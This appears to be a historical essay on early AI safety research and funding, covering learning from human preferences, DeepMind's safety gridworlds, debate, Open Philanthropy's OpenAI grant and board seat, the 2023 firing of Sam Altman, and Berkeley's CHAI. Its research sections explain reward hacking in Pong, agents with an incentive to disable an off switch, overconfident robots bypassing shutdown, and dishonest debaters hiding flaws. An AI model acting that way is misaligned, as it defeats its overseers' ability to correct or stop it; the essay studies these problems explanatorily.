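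The method is for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to define it. Almost anyone can recognise a backflip, for example, but few could write a formula that scores one from the angles of a robot's joints, and nobody can demonstrate one with a body shaped like the robot's. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described removing the need for hand-written goals as a step towards safe AI, because a goal that is slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

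Training begins with an agent that moves more or less at random. The software picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or says they can't tell. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise the reward that model predicts. As the agent improves, it produces new kinds of behaviour for people to compare, and the reward model keeps learning from their answers.

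The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip, and adding these up gives the clip's total. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose clip A shows the robot beginning to rotate and clip B shows it lying on the floor, and the model gives them totals of 2 and 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%.

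The training error for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The error is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, if the person prefers A, and −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, if the person prefers B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total error over all the comparisons, so a choice has a larger effect if the model gave it a low probability.

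Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

People also make mistakes. If the totals differed by 10, the formula would give the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single careless click could distort the model. The researchers therefore assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which keeps each clip's predicted chance from falling below 5%.

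To save people's time, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This was a crude way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

### Backflips, video games and endless rallies

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the movement. The researchers supplied the 900 comparisons it learned from, which took less than an hour of their time. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to move forward on one leg.

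To measure the method more carefully, Christiano and colleagues tested it on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. On one of these tasks, human feedback worked clearly better than automatic feedback based on the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

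Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but often did worse than agents trained on the real score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while an agent exploring at random rarely overtook one.

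The results with human feedback came from a single run on each task, so small differences between tasks could be due to luck. But the main finding, that people could train an agent by judging less than 1% of its behaviour, held across many tasks. The method was also cheap. The researchers estimated about $25 in computing for an Atari run and about $36 in labour for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage.

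One failure especially relevant to safety occurred in Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The resulting reward model captured only part of the game. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. This was a form of reward hacking in which the agent exploited the learned reward model instead of a badly written score. Collecting new comparisons throughout training gives people a chance to correct such behaviour, provided they can see it.

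The method's main limitation is that it teaches an agent to produce behaviour that people prefer when they look at it. For a backflip, that is nearly the same as good behaviour, but people often can't tell from a quick look whether a long legal argument or a computer program is correct.

The technique, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), proved far more useful for language than for robots. OpenAI had people compare outputs from its language model GPT-2, and later summaries of texts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how the company replaced crowd workers with a few hired contractors to get better judgements. OpenAI then used the technique to build InstructGPT, a model that follows users' instructions.

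The labs paid for research on getting agents to do what people want, and a few years later that research helped them make products. In 2017 the researchers presented the work mainly as a solution to a safety problem, so there is little reason to think they chose it for its commercial value. But its later success gave the labs a strong reason to keep investing in it, one they did not have for MIRI's kind of mathematics.

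### DeepMind's gridworlds

Comparing training methods was difficult without a common set of tests. In November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced nine small environments that cover eight safety problems. In each, an agent moves up, down, left or right to reach a goal on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares.

Each environment has a reward, which the agent sees and learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the researchers actually want. In a specification problem the two differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while doing something its designer would not want. In a robustness problem they are the same, but the agent faces a different difficulty, such as a bridge over lava that is in a different place when the researchers test the agent.

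One of the grids recreates the broken vase problem with a box. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The quickest route takes five steps and pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. The agent receives a reward of 45, but the hidden score subtracts 10 for the trapped box, leaving 35. A seven-step route leaves the box movable and scores 43 on both measures. An agent that learns only from the visible reward will trap the box because that route earns two more points.

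The off-switch grid gives the agent a much stronger incentive to misbehave. On the short route to the goal, the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the grids, gives a score of 42 for this route when nothing stops the agent. A longer route passes a button that disables the off switch and scores 38. A stopped agent keeps losing points until the episode ends at 100 steps, for a total of about −100. The short route therefore averages about −29 (half of 42 plus half of −100), so the agent scores higher on average by pressing the button. The hidden score excludes interrupted episodes, so on that measure leaving the switch alone is better, by 42 to 38.

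DeepMind trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the grids. With some tuning, both became quite good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores in the specification problems. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had a way to handle a faulty reward.

The test judges the agent by a score it never sees. Leike and colleagues accepted that this could seem unfair, but argued that real designers will also give systems incomplete goals and that an algorithm could still learn to behave cautiously. There is a stronger case against reading much into a good result, because each hidden score fits only one grid. An agent could learn to avoid pushing boxes into corners without learning anything about side effects in general. Leike and colleagues proposed the grids as a minimal check, reasoning that an algorithm that fails in such a simple setting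 is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one.

The grids became a standard test for this kind of research. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them among the field's benchmarks, and researchers have turned them into text so that language models can play. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the model gets the grid, its position and the available moves, but no explanation of the goal or what would be unsafe.

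In September 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog, which Vika (2018) announced on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Its first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, kept the categories of specification and robustness and added a third, assurance, which means monitoring and controlling a system once it is running. Assurance covered interpretability, which the team had left out of the gridworlds because it was hard to express as a grid. The three categories served as a broad framework for the blog's later posts.

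### Judging work that people can't check

By 2018 both teams were trying to extend human feedback to tasks that people could not judge by themselves. DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The method built on the 2017 approach of learning a reward function from human feedback and then training an agent on it. For harder tasks, people could use agents they had already trained to help them evaluate the next one.

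Suppose designers want to train a system to write a long novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so they first train simpler assistants to summarise the plot, check whether the characters stay consistent and find errors in the prose. People can judge each assistant's work fairly easily, and they then use the assistants' reports to judge the novel. The trained novel-writing system might later help them evaluate something harder still.

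*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* states that the plan assumes a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. The plan also assumes that judging a task is easier than doing it, which is often true but may not be when an expert's mistake looks convincing. Errors could also build up, since a flaw in the plot summariser would affect every later judgement that used it. The paper set out a research agenda but did not demonstrate that the plan worked. Leike later moved to OpenAI and co-led its Superalignment team, which also planned to use AI to help people supervise more capable AI.

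Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems could argue for opposite answers to a question while a human judge picks the winner. For example, if one system claims that a 10,000-line program has no security flaw and the other points to a particular line as flawed, the judge needs to check only the part of the program they disagree about. The researchers hoped that lying would lose because an opponent could always expose the lie.

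They supported this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists believe this class contains many problems whose answers the judge could not check with help from only one system.

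The guarantee applies only to perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. In the paper's experiment, two systems argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing a few pixels to a judge that was also a computer program. Irving and his co-authors said that natural-language debate with human judges was still a proposal. They also warned that the training process could be unsafe even if it eventually produced honest debaters.

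Trials with people soon exposed a serious difficulty, which Beth Barnes and Christiano, who studied debate at OpenAI, described in December 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step, so the judge has nothing specific to check.

By 2023 Irving was at Google DeepMind, and that year *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed out that the original method also had a theoretical weakness. It could require the honest debater to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. For a question that takes 100 basic steps to describe, that could mean around 2^100 steps, which no computer could carry out. The paper introduced new rules under which the honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps,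 even when the dishonest one can use exponentially many. In 2025, Irving and other researchers proposed further rules to deal with obfuscated arguments.

Debate has therefore led mainly to more theory, while learning from comparisons became a standard way to train commercial models. Researchers have kept working on debate outside the companies where it began. Irving and three co-authors used debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) to outline how a developer might argue that a system is safe enough to use. The Australian government's AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), and the country's industry department funded the work.

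## The $30 million grant to OpenAI and the board seat, 2017 to 2023

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal, and in March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

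The grant was general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend any of it on safety, and most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money to do some good anyway, but said its case for the grant depended on the partnership, particularly the chance to help shape how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

### The argument for a partnership

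Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organisation outside universities and government that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. A start-up called Vicarious might also have qualified, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to tell. A leading lab could give safety researchers a good place to work, make concern about AI risk more respectable and help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

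Karnofsky's focus on the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was another reason to fund a lab. If it came that soon, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than a group working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan for events ten or more years away, so it preferred to put itself in a position to learn and react rather than bet on one line of research.

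OpenAI was probably easier to join than DeepMind, which belonged to Google. OpenAI was a nonprofit in San Francisco, where Open Philanthropy was also based, and people at the two organisations already knew each other. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's leaders largely shared its values. It had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements, though it said it would not be surprised by new ones.

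Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He intended to encourage alignment research where he saw promising work to do, and to argue for high-quality basic research and careful analysis of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extremely important, but it had less reason to think that one director could steer it. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber used tax filings and archived web pages to work out who sat on the board each year. At the end of 2017, the six directors were four of OpenAI's founders (Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever), its first chief operating officer, and Karnofsky. Karnofsky had one vote in six, and Open Philanthropy did not explain how he would prevail if the founders disagreed with him.

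### How large the grant was

Open Philanthropy expected readers to find the size of the $30 million OpenAI grant surprising. It had given $1,186,000 to the 2015 grant round and $500,000 to MIRI. The OpenAI grant was almost 18 times as large as those two together and 60 times as large as the MIRI grant.

Hoffman (2017), an early critic of the grant, wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He did not list the other grants, but he was very likely right. For them to total $30 million, Open Philanthropy would have needed to give about $28.3 million more ($30,000,000 − $1,686,000) to recipients such as Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley, less than a year after Karnofsky said he had few AI grants ready to make.

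The sum was just as large relative to the field's budgets. When Open Philanthropy first investigated AI risk in 2015, it found that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together received about $2.2 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant alone would give OpenAI more than four times that amount each year.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the size of the grant. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It usually hesitated to provide too much of any organisation's budget, but OpenAI had substantial funding from other sources and would not become dependent on the grant. OpenAI's other funding also limited Open Philanthropy's influence, because an organisation that can manage without a donor has less reason to follow the donor's advice.

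### Advisers, housemates and a fiancée

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These relationships affected the decision to make the grant. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable labs largely because of its technical advisers' views, and two of the four advisers it had used in 2016 now worked at OpenAI. The relationships also affected oversight after the grant. Amodei led OpenAI's safety team, so Karnofsky would oversee the work of his housemate and future brother-in-law.

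Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing all this when it announced the grant. It also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations before deciding. But disclosing a conflict only lets people know that it exists, and Open Philanthropy did not explain in the disclosure why Karnofsky took the seat himself. It could have proposed a director who did not live with two of OpenAI's researchers.

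### Karnofsky's years on the board

Very little of what Karnofsky did as a director is public. His name appears in OpenAI's tax filings for every year from 2017 to 2021, so he was on the board when Musk left in February 2018 and when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI has not published how he voted or what he objected to.

People sympathetic to the grant have said, in general terms, that Holden Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. There is also a secondhand claim that the board seat led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement prevents anyone from describing. Both accounts are plausible, but outsiders can't check either.

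Karnofsky did not create OpenAI's safety team, which already existed under Amodei in 2016. OpenAI's best-known early safety result, a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from human comparisons, came out in June 2017, only three months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant. Karnofsky may have helped the team keep its standing and staff in later years.

Loeber dates Karnofsky's resignation to autumn 2021 and says he cited a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had worked at OpenAI and was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor, with her brother Dario. OpenAI had announced Dario's departure in December 2020, so Karnofsky stayed on the board for most of a year after his brother-in-law left, while Anthropic was getting started. He now works at Anthropic, as he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

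### Helen Toner takes a seat

OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September 2021 that Helen Toner had joined its board. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Altman welcomed her emphasis on safety.

Toner succeeded Karnofsky, her former manager, on the board, according to a December 2023 *Wall Street Journal* interview with her, republished by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. Loeber reasonably inferred that Karnofsky chose her, but no public document shows who nominated her. The terms Open Philanthropy published in 2017 did not give it the right to name a successor, and its three years of payments had ended by 2021. Karnofsky could have recommended Toner, but the other directors presumably had to agree.

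Toner still had several ties to the foundation. Open Philanthropy funded the Georgetown think tank. She also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that, according to Loeber, got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. The group's six advisers included a current Open Philanthropy employee and Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director. Loeber thought these links made Toner and McCauley too likely to vote together. The links are good evidence that the two women shared some of the foundation's concerns, but there is no public evidence that the foundation told either of them what to do.

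### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, the chief executive, and removed Brockman from the board. The four were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

Altman and Toner had quarrelled the month before. Toner had argued in a paper she co-wrote that OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT had pushed other companies to rush out their own products, while Anthropic had avoided adding to the hype by delaying its chatbot. Altman told her that such public criticism harmed OpenAI. According to people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, he then tried to persuade other directors to remove her. Some of them compared notes and concluded that he had given one director a false impression about whether another thought she should go.

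The quarrel was probably not the only cause of Altman's firing. Several directors already doubted his honesty, and Toner said the board fired him because it did not trust him, rather than over safety. She argued that the firing was still consistent with the board's duty to make sure OpenAI built AI responsibly, because directors can't supervise a company if they can't rely on what its chief executive tells them.

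More evidence came out in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

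Murati and Sutskever were senior OpenAI executives from outside Open Philanthropy's circle, so their testimony makes it harder to explain the firing as a plot by effective altruists. The account is still disputed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, publicly rejected what Toner and McCauley had said about it. The trial did not settle the dispute, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and nobody asked the jury whether the board was right to fire Altman. The judge dismissed those claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

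OpenAI's employees sided with Altman more strongly than the directors had expected. Many were ready to leave, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, offered Altman and Brockman jobs. An OpenAI lawyer told Toner that the directors could be breaching their legal duties if the company collapsed. She replied that letting it collapse would be consistent with OpenAI's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks better than people) benefits humanity. She later said she had been responding to intimidation and that the directors had worked hard to keep the company going.

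Altman returned as chief executive within a week. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. No one connected to Open Philanthropy now held the seat it had gained in 2017.

Three earlier departures had made the firing possible. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three of them, including LinkedIn's founder and a former congressman, left by July. Loeber thought that even one of them might have prevented the firing. If a simple majority was enough, that person would have needed to change the mind of one of the four directors who voted for it, because four votes would still have won on a board of seven. Two of the three could have tied the vote at four to four, and all three would have defeated it five to four.

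Toner's own vote was just as important. If someone loyal to Altman had held her seat, the board of six would have split three to three. The seat therefore gave a safety-minded director real power over OpenAI's leadership. That power lasted only until the employees threatened to leave, because the board could legally fire the chief executive but could not make anyone stay and work for his replacement.

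### Whether the grant did good

Hoffman objected to the deal in 2017 because $30 million seemed too little to explain why OpenAI would give up a board seat. It was only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders and backers had announced. If OpenAI did not need the money, he reasoned, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. People deciding which safety work to support would see OpenAI on the same list as MIRI and assume that experts on AI risk approved of it.

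One commenter on Hoffman's post replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. A second could not think of anyone who had taken Open Philanthropy's involvement as a sign that OpenAI was serious about safety. That is fairly convincing about the general public but less so about effective altruists, many of whom looked to Open Philanthropy for guidance on where to give and work. Some critics and defenders of the grant agree that the people who went to work at OpenAI mattered far more than the $30 million, but they disagree about whether those people made OpenAI safer or mainly sped it up. The grant was at most one of the reasons those people joined.

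Another commenter pointed out that pledges are not cash. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because a grant large enough to matter would help expand a lab he considered dangerous. So one of his two objections applies whether or not OpenAI needed the money.

Later figures suggest the grant mattered to OpenAI. KTVU reported that Musk, OpenAI's main funder at the start, contributed $38 million during its first years, so Open Philanthropy's commitment was almost four-fifths the size of his. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, implying total spending of around $32 million. At that rate, $10 million would cover nearly a third of a year's costs, and the whole grant would cover about eleven months.

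Eleven months is therefore a rough upper limit on how much the grant could have sped OpenAI up, and the true figure is probably much smaller. OpenAI's costs rose quickly, so the later payments covered a smaller share of them. If Open Philanthropy had refused, OpenAI could have asked its other donors for more or looked for investors sooner. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, about 33 times the size of the grant. The grant probably had some effect, though, because a research lab that runs short of money before it has impressive results may get worse terms or drop an expensive experiment.

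Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought that OpenAI had set some important precedents, and that without it, a similar company that cared less about the risks would probably have existed. He also distinguished whether the grant was good from whether OpenAI was good for the world, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

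That distinction is fair, so the grant needs its own defence. Someone could think OpenAI was harmful and still want a safety-minded person on its board. But Karnofsky would then have to show that his presence there changed something, and he gave no example in his answer. His claim about the company that would have existed instead also can't be tested.

The conflict-of-interest objection became stronger with time. In 2017 Karnofsky had close ties to OpenAI's safety researchers, which might have made him a better-informed but less independent director. After the Amodeis left to found Anthropic, those ties were to a competitor, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for the grant, bought shares in Anthropic. Karnofsky's resignation dealt with his own conflict, but it also meant that Open Philanthropy's head had no direct role at OpenAI when ChatGPT made the company famous a year later.

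Supporters can reply that representation on the board was worth having even if it did not always change the outcome. The events of November 2023 are the best test available, but people disagree about them. Those who think Altman had misled the board can argue that the seat helped directors act on a serious problem, and that they nearly succeeded. Critics of the firing can say that it led to safety-minded directors losing their seats and discredited them with OpenAI's staff. Neither outcome was foreseeable in 2017, so neither is much evidence of whether Open Philanthropy reasoned well when it made the grant.

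OpenAI later gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, one of the two advisers in the original disclosure, apparently without any grant. He joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Christiano will sit on the foundation's safety and security committee and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI was under much more public pressure over safety by then, so his appointment does not show that it would have offered Karnofsky a seat without a grant in 2017.

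### The review that never appeared

Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years. It planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or how Open Philanthropy itself thought. It would also ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how closely its leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks. Renewal would depend mainly on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing those risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

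No published review appears to answer these questions. Open Philanthropy had published a detailed follow-up on its grant to the Future of Life Institute, which checked whether Open Philanthropy had taken part in the grant round as it expected. It also explained why it renewed MIRI's funding. The OpenAI grant was about 25 times as large as the Future of Life Institute grant, but the public got less information about how it turned out.

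Open Philanthropy does not seem to have made another grant to OpenAI. By the time the three-year grant ended, OpenAI could raise money from investors, and another $10 million a year from a charity would have made little difference to it. This is a simpler explanation than the one some people settled on, that Open Philanthropy had privately reached a negative verdict on the grant.

Outsiders can answer some of the questions. OpenAI was clearly still a leading research group in 2020. It is less clear whether its leaders still agreed with Open Philanthropy, though several of its best-known safety researchers left that winter. Only the people involved can say whether Karnofsky's presence made a concrete difference, and directors generally have to keep a company's business confidential. Open Philanthropy's choice to influence OpenAI through a board seat therefore made the $30 million grant unusually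 hard for anyone else to evaluate.

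## University centres and fellowships, 2016 to 2024

In August 2016, seven months before it announced its much larger grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy committed $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's leader was Stuart Russell, whose agreement with Nick Bostrom had helped change Holden Karnofsky's mind about AI risk.

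### What a funder gets from a university

A computer science doctorate takes about five years in the United States, and a student can spend them on AI safety only if a professor will supervise the work and somebody will fund it. Karnofsky mainly wanted to increase the number of people in the field, and a centre could offer students both supervision and funding. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* also argued that a centre would let existing safety researchers spend more time on the subject and help establish it as part of mainstream machine learning.

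Russell's reputation was a large part of the case. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks from advanced AI. Its staff were also studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. This is weak evidence, because unsuccessful efforts may have included them just as often.

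A tenured professor can also criticise a lab without risking their job, unlike the safety researchers who work there. But Berkeley was never fully separate from the labs. Pieter Abbeel, one of Russell's partners in the centre, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, according to CHAI's *Our People*.

Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, but most of it was already committed, and the largest part was spread over ten years. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7–10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy did not wait for the decision because those grants were very competitive. It also thought a long commitment would help him recruit.

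Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. This made the grant easier to judge later, though advisers who shared a blind spot could all have misjudged the centre's reputation.

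### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell wanted engineers to stop giving AI systems a fixed objective, since the engineers might choose the wrong one. CHAI (2020) described machines that start out uncertain about what people want and keep learning this from people as they run. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is.

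In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Russell and three Berkeley colleagues used this idea to study whether a machine would let someone switch it off. As in DeepMind's off-switch grid, a machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist. The robot in the paper can act at once and bypass its owner, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the owner decides whether to press the switch.

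Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out its owner's garage. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner would be glad, which is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the boxes contain keepsakes, in which case throwing them away loses 10 points. The robot's goal is whatever the owner wants, so it gains or loses the same points.

If the robot acts at once, it scores 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it switches itself off, it scores 0. If it waits, the owner lets it continue when the plan is good and switches it off when the plan is bad, so it scores 6 points on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). Waiting is the best option, and the robot has no reason to disable the switch because the owner presses it only when the robot is about to make a mistake.

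Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general if the owner is perfectly rational. Waiting is never worse than the robot's next best option, and the advantage is the smaller of these two numbers:

(chance the plan is good) × (average benefit if it is good)

(chance the plan is bad) × (average harm if it is bad)

In the garage these are 6 and 4, so waiting is worth 4 points more than acting at once. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, the second number would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

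The result is more fragile when owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 points, still well above 2. The robot would do better to ignore the owner only if they were wrong more than 40% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure that the owner wants the garage cleared, acting at once is worth 9.8 points and waiting for a perfect owner is worth 9.9, so an error rate above 1% is enough to make the robot bypass the switch.

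Sometimes that is the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident machine will treat competent adults the same way.

Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a programming mistake could make a robot overconfident about what people want. He constructed cases in which errors in the robot's model of human preferences remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, the programmer of a robot that clears out garages might forget that people keep sentimental objects in boxes. The robot would see no possible harm in throwing out the boxes, so even a tiny chance that its owner was wrong to shut it down would be a reason to disable the switch. Carey wanted systems that shut down under weaker assumptions,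 for instance if engineers had correctly built and checked one small part of them.

This objection is strong because people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. Later mathematical work generalised the original result but did not remove the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot does for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) showed that when people are not fully rational, a robot must be uncertain for it to leave the switch alone, but uncertainty is not always enough.

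Russell's theory clearly explains why a machine should defer to people, but building it into the systems that companies sell remains a large engineering problem. The labs' language models do not contain an explicit list of possible human preferences with a probability for each, so engineers cannot simply add the right amount of uncertainty.

### What Berkeley produced

Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $200,000 in November 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*). In January 2021 it renewed its main grant for five years, at $11,955,246, more than double the original sum (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). By June 2022 Russell had found other donors, but Open Philanthropy was still paying for most of the centre's growth. It had provided over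 $17.1 million (EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*), while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a little under $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds slightly more than $120,000.

CHAI had branches at Michigan and Cornell (CHAI, 2022). In the year to April 2023, its students published 32 papers and four students finished doctorates (Russell, 2023, *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*). One went to DeepMind, one to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon and one to a postdoctoral post at Berkeley, while the fourth, Adam Gleave, founded FAR.ai, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The centre was supplying the labs with researchers, but most of this small group went elsewhere.

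Some of the centre's work had little to do with assistance games. Its researchers helped find a simple strategy that beat Go programs that normally play far better than any human, though a human opponent would not have fallen for it. This was a useful warning that a system can be superhuman on average and still have serious weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. They also studied how recommendation algorithms change what users want.

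### Georgetown's think tank

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a governance centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The grant was ten times the size of its first grant to Russell. Georgetown announced CSET as the country's largest centre of its kind in *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, and his team included a former senior CIA analyst of Chinese technology.

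Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that governments would soon face more demands to act on AI and would need good advice. Open Philanthropy worried that national security officials cared too much about having better technology than their rivals, and that a race for superiority could make accidents more likely or push countries into attacking first. It thought advisers with security experience had a better chance of persuading such officials than philosophers or computer scientists did.

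Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant could fail. The centre might be unable to give useful advice because nobody yet understood the risks of advanced AI well, and it might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI. Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

Matheny left for a White House job in 2021, and Dewey Murdick, a founding staff member, took over. Open Philanthropy had already given another $8 million that January (Open Philanthropy). It evidently trusted Murdick, because in August it added $38,920,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Together with its earlier grant, these come to about $102 million. For comparison, the Hewlett Foundation gave Georgetown $2 million in 2019 for a programme on AI and cybersecurity (Hewlett Foundation,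 *Georgetown University*).

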